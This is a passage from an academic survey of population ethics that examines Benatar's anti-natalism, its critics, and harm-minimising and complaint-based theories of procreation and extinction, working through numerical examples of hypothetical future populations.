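That judgment also keeps Empty from ranking above some futures that look much worse than Mixed. If the hundred fortunate people in Miserable were at +28 instead of +8, the total would be 2,800 − 2,700 = 100. The future would then be better than one in which the same thousand people were all at +0.05, and Empty would not be better than it, although 900 people would still have lives not worth living. A theorist whose main concern is for those 900 may well refuse to count the other hundred's happiness in this way, and Mogensen's argument gives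 her no reason to do otherwise.

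## Benatar's anti-natalism and its critics, 2006 to the present

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if people stopped having them and humanity died out. This goes further than caring most about people with bad lives, which is compatible with thinking that most lives are good. Vetter had reached a similar recommendation by comparing two possible children, one happy and one miserable, whereas Benatar applies the asymmetry to the pains and pleasures of a single child.

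### Pain, pleasure and never existing

Benatar compares a scenario in which a person exists with one in which she never does.

| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar's controversial claims are about never existing. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, judged by the interests of the person who would have existed. The absence of pleasure, he claims, is bad only if it deprives somebody, and never existing deprives nobody. He calls this absence "not bad", meaning that it is no worse than the pleasure of someone who exists. Never existing therefore has an advantage with respect to pain, while existing has no advantage with respect to pleasure.

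Benatar's argument does not depend on the proportion of pleasure to pain in a life. He accepts that an otherwise perfectly blissful life that contains one pinprick is worse for the person than no life at all, though he adds that the harm would be tiny and that benefits to others could easily outweigh it. The only exception is a life with nothing bad in it, where he writes that "we should be indifferent between such an existence and never existing".

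In Mixed, Oppressed and Miserable, everyone suffers at least one unit, so existence harms all 1,000 people in each. Present people fare equally well in every future, so no benefit to them can make up for this harm. Empty is therefore better than all three. If the one miserable person in Mixed were raised to +6, Mixed and Empty would both score 0 under the additive asymmetry, but Benatar would still prefer Empty because of the suffering in each happy life.

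Benatar's view gives people in Oppressed the complaint that contractualists struggled to find. A woman there can object to her own birth because it was bad for her, even if she could never have had a freer life. But someone born into the happiest free society could object on the same grounds. Domination adds to the harm of being born only by making a person's life worse.

Benatar supports the table by pointing to other judgments it explains, including the procreation asymmetry. People also avoid conceiving a child out of concern for that child, but it sounds odd to conceive one for the same reason. They can regret, for a child's sake, having created a miserable child, but nobody regrets, for a child's sake, having failed to create a happy one. They feel sad about suffering in a distant country, but not about the absence of happy people on an uninhabited island.

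A complaint-based theory can explain much of this without assuming that absent pain is good even when nobody exists, or that a pinprick makes an otherwise blissful life a harm. Benatar considers a different rival explanation, that people have no duty to create happy children because raising them takes large sacrifices. He replies that people would then have the duty whenever the sacrifice was small. That is a fair answer to the appeal to sacrifice, but it doesn't address the appeal to complaints.

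### Putting numbers in the table

One reply accepts Benatar's four judgments but weighs them against each other. Suppose the absence of a pain is exactly as good as its presence would be bad. Existing is then worth a person's happiness minus her suffering, while never existing is worth the suffering she avoids. Existing comes out better whenever a life has more than twice as much happiness as suffering. Adding up the figures for everyone gives these totals:

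| Future | Value of these people existing | Value of their never existing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed | 5,990 | 1,004 |
| Oppressed | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Miserable | −1,900 | 3,700 |

The method now ranks Mixed above Empty, but it still ranks Oppressed below Empty, even though everyone in Oppressed has more happiness than suffering. In effect, it counts suffering twice, once as a harm of existing and once as a benefit of not existing.

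Benatar rejects the method with an analogy. Sick often falls ill but has the capacity to recover quickly. Healthy lacks this capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, yet gives him no advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. If we used the numbers above, Sick would be better off than Healthy whenever his quick recoveries spared him more than twice the suffering he went through, which is absurd.

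The analogy is questionable because quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure seems good in itself. Benatar answers that any comparison between two existing people has to use a merely useful good, because an existing person who lacked something good in itself would always be deprived. This explains his choice of example but does not independently support the disputed claim that pleasure gives existence no advantage.

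### Why Benatar thinks lives are worse than they seem

In his third chapter, Benatar gives a separate argument, meant to persuade even readers who reject the table. Most people rate their lives as good, but he thinks their ratings are unreliable for three reasons. People recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future, a tendency psychologists call the Pollyanna principle. They adapt to misfortune and lower their expectations. And they compare their lives with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares. Evolution would favour such habits, since people who saw their lives as bad might have fewer children.

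Benatar also argues that the quality of a life depends on more than its happiness minus its suffering. He holds that a life that starts well and steadily declines is worse than one with the same good and bad in the opposite order. Some suffering may be so severe that no later good can make up for it. Benatar compares a life with 15 units of good and 5 of bad to one with 70 of good and 50 of bad. The second has the higher balance, 20 against 10, but one could reasonably prefer the first. He cites Dax Cowart, whose doctors saved him against his will after a gas explosion burned two-thirds of his body. Cowart went on to live well but still maintained that his later life had not been worth the treatment.

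None of this implies that people should want to die. Benatar distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and thinks a life has to be much worse before it is not worth continuing. People who already exist usually have a strong interest in going on living, while nobody has an interest in coming into existence.

If Benatar is right, the welfare levels stipulated for Mixed may be unattainable, and even a future that its inhabitants praised could resemble Miserable. The psychological evidence supports only the weaker claim that people overrate their lives. It does not establish by how much, and people can overrate their lives without their welfare being negative.

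### The case for dying out

Benatar says that the ideal number of people is zero. He calculates that if every couple has three children, one couple will have 88,572 descendants within ten generations, and he counts each of those births as a harm.

Benatar finds the same answer in John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, and thought they would make the position of the worst off as good as possible. Benatar supposes that they also don't know whether they will exist. Any large population will include some terrible lives, and the only way to improve the position of those people is not to create them, so the choosers would choose a population of zero. The philosopher Michael Bayles had concluded the opposite, that people should create as many others as possible, because those who never exist receive no goods and so are the worst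 off. Benatar replies that missing goods are not bad for people who never exist.

Benatar distinguishes two ways a species can end. In a killing-extinction, people or natural forces kill its members until none are left. In a dying-extinction, its members live out their lives and nobody replaces them. The distinction depends on whether lives are cut short, although Torres describes killing-extinction as roughly involuntary and dying-extinction as not. A virus that painlessly sterilised everyone would cause a dying-extinction that nobody had chosen. Benatar objects to killing-extinction because an early death is usually a further harm to the person who dies, and because killing people without proper justification wrongs them.

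Even a dying-extinction, in which people die without being replaced, would be hard on the last generation, who would have nobody younger to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead. But some generation will have to be the last. Benatar argues that earlier extinction is better because postponing it would not prevent this hardship and would add the suffering of all the generations in between.

Benatar sees nothing to regret once humanity is extinct. He doubts that a world is worse for lacking rational agents or diversity if nobody misses them, and thinks that these things could not outweigh the suffering in human life anyway. Torres notes that an empty world therefore seems good on Benatar's view, not just less bad than ours. Roberts adds that if people must choose the better outcome, anti-natalism makes extinction obligatory, even when the new people would be happy and would burden nobody.

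Benatar allows one possible exception, which he calls phased extinction. If everyone stopped having children at once, billions of people might grow old in a collapsing society. A few smaller generations could shrink the population first, so fewer people would grow old that way.

Suppose that if births ended immediately, 1,000 living people would each suffer 4 extra units, or 4,000 in all. Having 500 children would prevent this, but each child would suffer, say, 3 units in ordinary life and another 4 as a member of the last generation. The children's suffering would total 500 × 7 = 3,500 units, so having them would reduce the harm. If ordinary life contained 5 units of suffering, the total would be 500 × 9 = 4,500, and having them would increase the harm.

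Benatar thinks a plausible theory might permit births during a phased extinction whenever they minimise total harm. Another theory might hold that people have a right not to be created, which only a much larger reduction in harm could override. On that view, reducing harm by 500 units might not be enough, because the present generation would be using its children to spare itself. If the right were absolute, no reduction would be enough. Benatar doesn't claim to know whether phased extinction would reduce harm in practice, and he denies that today's parents can use it to justify having children, since the world is nowhere near a sudden collapse in population.

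### Shiffrin's argument from consent

Seana Shiffrin offered another argument for anti-natalism in "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), though she seems unwilling to conclude that having children is always wrong. As Benatar explains it, her argument doesn't require his table and can hold even if creating people benefits them.

Shiffrin argues that a rescuer may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is the only way to save her life. But nobody may break it to give her a better memory or twenty extra IQ points, even if she would gain more than she lost. Without consent, people may harm someone to prevent a greater harm, but not to confer what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit. Parents impose the harms of life on a child who cannot consent beforehand and who faced no danger before they created her.

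Shiffrin also argues that parents can't assume the child would have agreed to be created. Not creating her would do her no harm, while the harms of life may be severe and are hard to escape. Nor could parents base a guess about her consent on her own values or attitude to risk, since she doesn't have any yet.

Critics reply that breaking the patient's arm is wrong because she is an autonomous adult with a right over her own body. Parents may sometimes impose a harm on a small child for the child's overall good, so perhaps they may do the same for a child they create. Benatar thinks Shiffrin needs part of his table to answer this objection. If existence can't be in a child's interests, parents can't impose its harms for the child's sake. But adding this claim makes Shiffrin's argument much less independent of Benatar's.

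Shiffrin's argument also concerns how people may treat one another, so it doesn't imply a ranking of futures. Someone could accept it and still think that Mixed is better than Empty, just as someone could think the world would be better if people had excellent memories, but refuse to break anyone's arm to bring that about.

### Mogensen's painless life

Mogensen grants Benatar's judgments about pain and pleasure for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion Benatar draws from them, that a life with bad parts and neutral parts must be bad overall. Benatar's inference applies the decomposition principle within one life.

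Mogensen imagines Davina, whose life would have two periods. In one possible life, (5, −1), she is blissful in the first period and suffers mildly in the second. In another, (1, 1), she is modestly happy throughout and never suffers. The first life seems better for her, because the gain in the first period more than makes up for the later suffering. So if never existing were better for her than (5, −1), it would also be better than (1, 1). But Benatar accepts that never existing is not better than a life without suffering. It follows that never existing isn't better for Davina than (5, −1), a life with some suffering in it.

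Benatar's "indifferent" can't mean that every painless life is exactly as good as never existing. Broome's objection to exact equality applies within a life too, since Davina is plainly better off at (2, 2) than at (1, 1). Benatar would do better to say that a painless life is neither better nor worse than never existing. Mogensen's argument needs only the claim that it is not worse.

In Mixed, each of the 999 fortunate people has 7 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. If such a life is better than a painless life with 1 unit of happiness, never existing isn't better for any of them. The case is less clear in Oppressed, where each person has 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. A theorist who counted suffering double would value that life at −1, below every painless life. The argument doesn't cover the one miserable person in Mixed, since no painless life is worse than hers.

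Benatar could reply that real lives contain suffering too severe for any pleasure to outweigh, and so are worse than even a dull, painless life. Mogensen's argument would then fail for those lives. But Benatar's case would then depend on how bad lives actually are, and it would no longer show that a life with only a pinprick of pain is worse than never existing. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, likewise accepts the asymmetry but denies that it shows that it is better never to have been.

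### Creating people who will be glad of it

Pallies argues in *Pessimism and procreation* that even if Benatar is right that existence makes people worse off, having children could often be permissible, because parents can often know that their children will approve of having been created.

Pallies compares this to a child waking a sick father to watch a meteor shower. Losing sleep will make the father worse off overall, but the child knows that he will be glad to have seen the shower. His future approval weakens the reason against waking him without itself being a reason to wake him, so the child's wish for company can be enough to make waking him permissible. The approval would count for less if the father would suffer terribly, if he was mistaken about the harm to his health, or if he approved only because he hated himself.

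As evidence that most people approve of their lives, Pallies cites surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most of whom were at least moderately satisfied. Studies also suggest that more than 15 per cent of American adolescents had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Pallies acknowledges that neither figure directly measures whether people are glad they were created.

Benatar would call this approval a product of bias. Pallies answers that bias is a problem for beliefs, which aim at truth, but not always for attitudes. A father at a gymnastics competition may cheer most for his daughter without believing that her routine was the best. Most people wouldn't wish to have been swapped at birth with another baby, even if the swap would have given them better friends and a better life. They are attached to the people they actually love, and Pallies sees nothing inappropriate in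 that.

This argument is a good defence of people who are glad to be alive, but a weaker defence of their parents' decision to have them. The sick father already has his own values when his child wakes him, whereas a baby's attachments exist only because her parents created her. Pallies concedes that souls choosing between lives before birth, with no attachments yet, would have no reason to prefer the worse life. Prospective parents choose for someone in much the same position.

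The argument might also allow parents to create the 900 people with bad lives in Miserable if those people would approve of their lives for good reasons, although Empty would still be the better future. A regime that taught its subjects to love their servitude could produce such approval on a large scale, and Pallies would have to show that ignorance or manipulation made that approval worthless.

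Andrea Sauchelli draws nearly the opposite lesson from pessimism to Pallies. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, starts from the view that human existence is bad overall for humans because of a form of evil it causes, and concludes that humanity has a collective duty to end procreation, provided that ending it doesn't produce more of the same evil. The proviso deals with the problem behind Benatar's phased extinction, which is that stopping too fast might make things worse. A collective duty doesn't settle what one couple should do when nobody else is stopping, which is the case Pallies's argument addresses.

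### The premise that leads to anti-natalism

Victim-based theorists already accept that people who never exist have no complaint. To reach Benatar's conclusion, they must also accept that happiness in a person's life cannot make up for suffering in the same life when the alternative is that she never exists. Horton, Podgorski and Pummer all reject this second claim.

A theorist could avoid the added premise by arguing that every actual life falls below zero, but she would need far stronger evidence than the psychological evidence Benatar offers. She could also adopt Shiffrin's rule about consent, which might forbid having children without implying that Empty is the better future. Vetter's argument needs another premise, that one possible child's happiness can't justify the risk of another's misery. Benatar's premise is the most demanding of these because it applies even when nobody's life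 goes badly. It would count Amy as a victim, whose sixty years of happiness include six months of suffering.

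## Theories that minimise losses to the people who exist, 2012 to 2025

Benatar measures each life against never existing. A person can also compare her life with a better one that somebody could have given her, and several philosophers have built theories on losses of this kind. Meacham worked out one in detail in 2012, and it can require extinction even when every future life would be good.

### How Meacham measures harm

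In his Harm Minimizing View, Meacham defines a person's peak as the highest welfare she has in any outcome the agent could bring about. An outcome harms her if she exists in it and her welfare is below her peak, and the harm is as large as the gap. The harm an option does is the sum of these gaps across everyone harmed, and an option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm.

Suppose two people will exist whatever happens, and an agent can give them 10 each or give one of them 15 and the other 0. The equal outcome does 5 units of harm and the unequal outcome does 10, so the agent must choose the equal one. A utilitarian would agree, because 20 is more than 15. If the same people exist in every outcome, their peaks are fixed, and minimising harm is the same as maximising total welfare.

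The two theories differ when the choice affects who exists. Meacham counts non-existence as 0 when he works out a person's peak, but he holds that an outcome can harm only the people who exist in it. In a choice between Mixed and Empty, Mixed harms the person at −4 by 4, because her peak is 0, and does not harm the other 999 people, who are at their peak. Empty harms nobody, because the people who miss out on good lives do not exist there. If the alternative is Empty, Miserable does 2,700 units of harm and Oppressed does none, since everyone in Oppressed is at +2 and would count as 0 in Empty.

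The figures match the earlier complaint tallies, but here they determine what an agent may do. Meacham doubts that any ranking of outcomes can be relevant to duty without depending on which options are available. On his theory, an agent choosing between Mixed and Empty has a duty to choose Empty.

### Matching people across outcomes

Under the theory so far, Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl does nothing wrong by having a child at +5 when she could wait and have a different child at +10. Neither child exists in the other outcome, so each is at its peak. Meacham responds by changing who counts as the same person for moral purposes. He borrows an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if a suitably similar person in another possible world is a plumber. Lewis called that person Bob's counterpart and thought that which similarities matter depends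 on the context of the conversation, but Meacham wants a rule that stays the same in every context.

Meacham's rule, which he calls a saturating counterpart relation, pairs the people in one outcome with the people in another. Nobody has more than one counterpart, and no two people share one. The rule pairs people who exist before the choice with themselves, then pairs as many of the others as possible, regardless of who they are. If more than one pairing is still possible, Meacham uses one that minimises the harm in the outcome he is assessing. Anyone without a counterpart counts as having a welfare of 0 in the other outcome.

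The girl's two possible children are now counterparts, so having a child right away does 5 units of harm and waiting does none. The rule also avoids the repugnant conclusion. If an agent can create either ten people at +100 or a vast population at +1, ten members of the vast population each fall 99 units short. Creating the vast population therefore does 990 units of harm, while creating the ten happy people does none.

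Meacham allows that critics might call the theory only "person-affecting-ish". The girl's two possible children may share nothing but their mother, and it is hard to see why one child's good prospects should give the other a complaint. *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-affecting views and saturating counterpart relations"* (Koehler, 2021), written for colleagues at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the pairing poorly motivated. But the pairing does give people a complaint about the conditions they were born into, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Appeals to rights and to types of person had struggled to do this.

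### Oppressed beside a free alternative

Suppose an agent could also bring about Free, a future with 1,000 people at +6 and no domination. Everyone in Oppressed then has a counterpart in Free who is 4 units better off.

| Available futures | Harm in each | Permissible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, Empty | Mixed 4; Empty 0 | Empty |
| Miserable, Empty | Miserable 2,700; Empty 0 | Empty |
| Oppressed, Empty | Oppressed 0; Empty 0 | Either |
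| Oppressed, Free, Empty | Oppressed 4,000; Free 0; Empty 0 | Free or Empty |

Oppressed becomes impermissible although nothing in it has changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle of decision theory which implies that adding an option should not change how two others compare. Meacham has defended such violations with a case from Pete Graham. Two people are drowning in a lake full of crocodiles, and a bystander can save one of them but would lose a leg. Most people think she may either save one or stay on the shore. But if she could save both and lose the same leg, it would be wrong to save only one. A founder who chooses Oppressed over Free seems open to a similar criticism.

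The criticism concerns welfare, not domination, so Oppressed would do no harm if people in Free were also at +2. Meacham suggests that a theory like his could include justice or desert in its measure of welfare. If domination lowered each person's welfare by 3 units, everyone in Oppressed would be at −1, and creating them would do 1,000 units of harm even if Empty were the only alternative.

None of this makes Free better than Empty. Empty harms no one, so a populated future can at best tie with it. An agent who could give a thousand people good lives may therefore choose extinction instead, however good those lives would be.

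### Koehler's council and Hutchinson's worry

Koehler objects that the theory could require people to destroy the world. In Koehler's example, a council of nuclear powers in the year 2100 can destroy the planet with bombs. Bombing would do 129 billion units of harm to the seven billion people alive. If humanity survived, ten trillion future people would live well and one trillion would have a wellbeing of −1, so survival would do a trillion units of harm. The theory gives no special weight to killing and no weight to the ten trillion good lives, so the council must choose the lesser harm and drop the bombs.

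In the discussion of Koehler's summary, Meacham replied, much as he had to Holtug, that the case stirs up feelings about rights, other species and works of art. To remove them, he imagined creating people on a new planet, inside machines that supply all their experiences, while life on Earth goes on. An agent can create either seven billion people at −10 or about eleven trillion people, of whom ten trillion are at +50, six billion at +10 and roughly one trillion at −1. Creating the smaller population does 63 billion units of harm, because each person in it could have been at −1. Creating the larger one does 994 billion, one unit for each person at −1 who has no counterpart in the smaller population. The agent must therefore create the smaller population. Meacham did not think this verdict was very bad, although his untutored intuition probably favoured the larger population. Many readers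 will find it as troubling as the verdict on the bombing, even though this case involves neither killing nor extinction.

Michelle Hutchinson, who reviewed the summary, noticed that the theory can require extinction even if nobody would have a bad life. There is usually more than one way to distribute welfare in a future population, and each way may be better for somebody. Meacham illustrated her worry with a case in which an agent can create three people with welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, create three people at 2 each, or create nobody.

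The unequal future does a harm of 1, because the person at 1 could have had 2. The equal future also does a harm of 1, because one person in it has a counterpart at 3. Creating nobody does no harm, so it is obligatory. Without the empty option, the two populated futures would tie and both would be permissible. Adding 1,000 to every life would change none of this, since harm in this theory depends only on the gaps.

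Free can lose to Empty in the same way. Suppose an agent can choose Free, Miserable or Empty. Miserable contains a hundred people at +8, who are 2 units better off than their counterparts in Free, so Free does 200 units of harm. Miserable does 8,100, because its other 900 people are 9 units worse off than their counterparts in Free. The agent must choose Empty, which harms no one because no one exists in it. Free would have been permissible if Miserable had been impossible. Adding Miserable makes it wrong to create a thousand people with free and happy lives, because a hundred of them would have been slightly better off in a terrible society.

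Meacham had already discussed a similar case in his paper, crediting it to James Patten. An agent can create two people at well-being levels 5 and 10, two people at 6 and 9, or nobody. Meacham accepts that the agent must create nobody. He thinks this seems odd only because each pair would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody, and readers wrongly apply that verdict to the three-way choice. He compares this to a choice between creating two people at 5 and 10, two people at 10 and 20, or nobody. Creating the pair at 5 and 10 now seems wrong, though it would have been permissible if the better pair had not been an option.

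The comparison with Graham's case helps less than it seems to. An agent who creates people at 5 and 10 when she could have created them at 10 and 20 should have chosen the better pair, just as Graham's bystander should have saved both swimmers. In Patten's case, each person has a complaint because another option would have been better for them, but the theory forbids that option too. The agent can avoid both complaints only by not creating two people who would have had good lives. One can therefore accept that adding options may change the verdicts on existing ones without accepting that extinction is obligatory here.

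Koehler suggested that Meacham could deny that real choices ever have three options, since an agent is always deciding whether or not to do a particular thing. But Koehler noted that Meacham's treatment of other puzzles in population ethics depends on three-way choices. In his reply, Meacham doubted that the use of counterparts was the source of the problem. If the same three people would exist in both populated futures, the verdict follows from ordinary identity too. A theorist could avoid it by never comparing the welfare of people who do not yet exist, but would then have to let parents give a child a life barely worth living when they could have given that same child a wonderful one without sacrificing anything. Meacham said he had no firm view about which theory was right, and that total utilitarianism sometimes attracted him.

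### Objections that lead somewhere worse

According to *Harms and objections* (McDermott 2019), the most serious problem for harm minimisation is that it forbids people to create happy lives if they could have made some of those lives happier at the expense of others. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell 2026) illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross.

| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
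|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave Bob out | 1 | none | 9 |
| Give both good lives | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Sacrifice Anne to Bob | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Minimising harm means not creating Bob, even though creating him would make Anne better off, at 10, and give him a good life. Bob could complabout being at 10 rather than 1,000, but never creating him would not benefit him. Horton calls such objections "backfiring". The requirement to avoid creating good lives because they could have been better is known as the problem of improvable-life avoidance.

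McDermott keeps the idea of harm but limits who can object to it. As Campbell explains the theory, a person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative would be better for her and do less harm in total. Bob has no reasonable objection to being at 10, because the only option better for him does more harm. The same limit solves Hutchinson's problem. The person at 1 would prefer the equal future, but that future does just as much harm, so she has no reasonable objection. The person in the equal future who could have had 3 has no reasonable objection either. Both populated futures are permissible, and so is creating nobody.

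Mixed is still impermissible if Empty is available. The one miserable person in Mixed would be better off in Empty, which also does less harm, so her objection stands no matter how many others are happy.

Horton adds conditions that protect Mixed. For someone to object reasonably under his rule, which Thornley quotes in full, an alternative must be better for that person and give more total welfare to the people who actually exist. The people who would exist under the alternative must also have more total welfare than those who actually exist. Except in circular cases, the alternative must also be one that nobody can reasonably object to. The further people in Mixed have a total welfare of 5,990 and would have 0 in Empty, so the miserable person has no reasonable objection. The people in Miserable have a total welfare of −1,900, so its 900 victims do have a reasonable objection.

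It follows that nobody can ever reasonably object to the future with the highest total welfare. If present people are unaffected, Horton's theory cannot require extinction when any available future has a positive total. But if the hundred lucky people in Miserable were again at +28, enough to make the total positive, the other 900 would lose their objection to being created. Horton's theory is still about individual complaints, but whether they are reasonable depends on a sum much like the utilitarian's.

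Horton's rule also does not entirely avoid the problem of improvable lives. Thornley imagines that an agent can create Amy alone at 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. The rule forbids creating both people at 49, since Bobby could have had 100, but permits creating Amy alone at 1, which gives her a much worse life and Bobby no life at all.

Campbell argues that further repairs will also fail, at least for theories that always permit an option that harms nobody. His proof uses a choice between three options:

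- Ella exists alone at −9.
- Ella and a very large number of other people are all at +1.
- Ella is at −10 and the others are at +1,000.

Leaving Ella alone at −9 seems wrong, since she and everyone else could have had good lives. But putting everyone at +1 also seems wrong if enough other people could have been far better off. And it would be strange if an agent had to put Ella at −10, because without the option of +1 for everyone, leaving her at −9 would have harmed nobody. A theory that includes all three judgments forbids every option. McDermott and Horton both permit leaving Ella at −9 when there is only one other person, a verdict Campbell calls "absurdly sadistic". The proof makes it look unlikely that any theory of complaints avoids serious problems, but it doesn't support extinction, since Ella exists in every option.

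### Roberts on which losses count

Roberts bases her theory on two principles. Under her existence condition, a world is worse than another, or a choice made in it is wrong, only if that world is worse for someone who exists in it than some other world that people could have brought about. Under her loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against a world only if that person exists there. Roberts calls the losses of people who exist "ordinary" and the losses of people who never exist "existential". The person at −4 in Mixed has an ordinary loss, and the people who would have been happy have only existential losses in Empty.

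In this example, Empty therefore cannot be worse than any other future, because nobody who exists in it could have fared better. This holds even if Free would have contained a trillion people. Roberts holds that leaving people out makes a world better if the fuller world is worse for at least one person in it and the emptier world is worse for nobody in it. By this principle, Empty is better than both Mixed and Miserable.

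Roberts holds that happy successors make a world neither better nor worse, a verdict she calls restricted neutrality. It covers Free only if no available world is better for any of the people in Free. She needs this restriction to answer Broome. If the same thousand people could live in Oppressed or in Free, she has to say that Oppressed is worse than Free and also worse than Empty. Like Meacham, she can rank an empty world above one full of lives worth living because those lives could have been better. But she does not match people in one world with different people in another. So if Free would contain a different thousand people, nobody in Oppressed has an ordinary loss, and these principles give no reason to rank Oppressed below Empty.

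One of Roberts's examples shows why the available alternatives might matter in this way. A person could live alone at a wellbeing level of 10, or she could live alongside a second person. If she exploits the second person, perhaps as a slave, she is at 12 and the other is at 1. If she treats her as an equal, both are at 5. Roberts denies that adding the exploited person improves the world, even though her life is worth living and her exploiter gains, because she could have had 5. Rulers who could have given the same subjects better lives cannot defend a society like Oppressed by pointing out that those subjects' lives are worth living.

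Roberts's view is less definite about Hutchinson's problem. Suppose the same three people could have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, or of 2 each. Somebody in each future could have fared better in the other, so restricted neutrality does not rule out either future being worse than Empty. It does not follow that either is worse, because the existence condition states only what is necessary for a world to be worse. Meacham observed that his view almost matches Roberts's earlier work in its verdicts, but hers gives none in some cases where his does. The lack of a verdict is an advantage here, since it avoids making extinction obligatory.

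Roberts also offers a looser restriction, under which a better alternative matters only if it is not "ruled morally out of bounds". If inequality ruled out the future at 1, 2 and 3, for instance, no acceptable alternative would be better for anyone in the equal future, and Empty would not outrank it. Likewise, if the suffering of 900 people put Miserable out of bounds, the comparison with Miserable would not count against Free. But if both ways of distributing welfare are acceptable, the looser restriction doesn't protect either of them. Roberts then needs a further principle for conflicts between the people who would exist, and her two principles don't guarantee that it will favour creating them.

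### McMahan's claim that extinction would be the worst outcome

In "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation" (2024), McMahan tries to explain why extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events". He begins with Glover's infertility pill. In Roberts's numbers, the pill raises the wellbeing of everyone alive from 8 to 10 but prevents a great many further lives at 10. If taking it makes things worse, the reason must involve the people who never exist. McMahan concludes that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, whether or not they ever exist, and that a good life benefits the person who lives it.

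Roberts accepts all three claims but denies that they explain why extinction is bad. McMahan also needs to show that what people lose by never being born counts against the world in which they never exist. Roberts's loss distinction thesis relies on the point that a person can matter in every possible world even if some of her losses do not. Roberts argues that neither McMahan's comparison of happy and miserable children nor his case of the distant planet rules out this thesis.

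This reply shows that a step in McMahan's explanation is unsupported, but not that it is false. Roberts supports her thesis with the idea that parents must treat their children well but were never obliged to have them. Many people would agree, but because this idea is about duty, someone who accepts it can still believe that a world is worse for lacking happy people whom nobody had a duty to create.

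McMahan recognises a difficulty of his own in a passage that Roberts quotes. A weak reason to create happy people would make the reason to avoid extinction weaker than many people believe, while a strong one would explain why extinction matters but would also give people a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. In a separate article, *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), McMahan argues that there is a reason to create well-off people, but that it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off.

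Suppose each unit of lifetime welfare above zero has a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and each unit below zero has a weight of 1. Mixed then scores 5,994*w* − 4, so it ranks above Empty whenever *w* is greater than about 1/1,500. Even a very weak reason to create happy people therefore reverses the verdict that one miserable life in a thousand makes extinction better. Miserable scores 800*w* − 2,700, so it ranks below Empty at every weight. On this weighting, extinction is therefore not the worst possible outcome unless a future like Miserable is practically impossible.

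Roberts warns that denying that any future could be worse than extinction may commit McMahan to drastically lowering the welfare of everyone who will ever live for the tiniest chance that humanity survives forever. A small weight avoids this but leaves little reason to prefer survival. If *w* is 0.001, Mixed scores just under 2, so a loss of 2 units among present people would make Empty better again.

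## Theories on which happiness permits creation but never requires it, 2012 to 2024

On McMahan's weighting, we have a reason to create happiness that is like our reason to prevent suffering, but weaker. On other philosophers' theories, the happiness in a life can make it permissible to create the person despite her suffering, but it never makes it wrong not to create her. The good lives in Mixed could then make it permissible to bring Mixed about despite its one bad life, without making it obligatory.

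### Requiring and permitting reasons

The distinction comes from the philosopher Joshua Gert, and Pummer illustrates it with two rescues. A boulder is about to crush a stranger. In one case, a bystander can stop it without sacrificing anything, by pressing a button that raises a wall. In the other, she can stop it only by putting her legs in its path and losing them. The stranger's life gives her a requiring reason to act in both cases, so it would be wrong not to press the button. But in the second case, the loss of her legs gives her a permitting reason strong enough to excuse a refusal, without making the sacrifice wrong. Muddy shoes would also give her a permitting reason, but one far too weak to excuse letting someone die.

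In 2012 Per Algander, whom Pummer cites as a forerunner, used a distinction of this kind to defend the procreation asymmetry. On his view, a child's happiness can favour having her without requiring it. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* likewise states the view as a claim about requiring reasons, which leaves room for reasons that merely justify having a happy child. The parallel with the rescue is imperfect, because the bystander needs an excuse for refusing, while on these theories a couple who decline to have a happy child do not.

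In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) used the distinction to argue against the longtermist claim that people must do whatever is best for the far future. His main example, as Southan's *Summary* of the paper presents it, is a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she decides. If her options are a mildly happy child or no child, she may choose either. She may also choose no child over a gloriously happy one. If she has all three options, Mogensen thinks she may still have the mildly happy child, since nobody would be worse off. By repeating this choice, she could fill the future with mildly happy people instead of gloriously happy ones.

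The far future's happiness may still have enormous permitting strength, perhaps enough to justify neglecting present duties for its sake. Pummer considers a similar worry about someone who can either save 100 living people or use the same resources for a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people. If permitting strength grew in proportion to expected happiness, the gamble would seem easy to justify. Pummer leaves open how to combine numbers with risk, so his theory doesn't yet settle whether that person may let the 100 die.

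### Thomas on gambles and groups

Hiroko knows how happy each child would be, but Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, considers cases where nobody knows. In one case, Eve, if created, will have a welfare of 100 if a tossed coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. A theory that minimises expected harm forbids creating her, for the same reason as in Vetter's table. Thomas rejects this result and proposes that people may create someone whose expected welfare is positive.

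He then extends the permission from one person to a group. Suppose three people will exist, two with a welfare of 10 and one with a welfare of −1, and each is equally likely to be the one at −1. Each then has an expected welfare of about 6.3. If it is permissible to take such a gamble for one person, it should be permissible to take it for all three. Since the outcome is certain to be two good lives and one bad one, it should also be permissible to create that mixture when everyone knows who will have the bad life.

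Thomas bases this argument on three principles:

- Two choices call for the same verdict if each person faces the same chances in both.
- They also call for the same verdict if they differ only in who ends up in which position.
- Multiplying the number of people in every position makes no difference.

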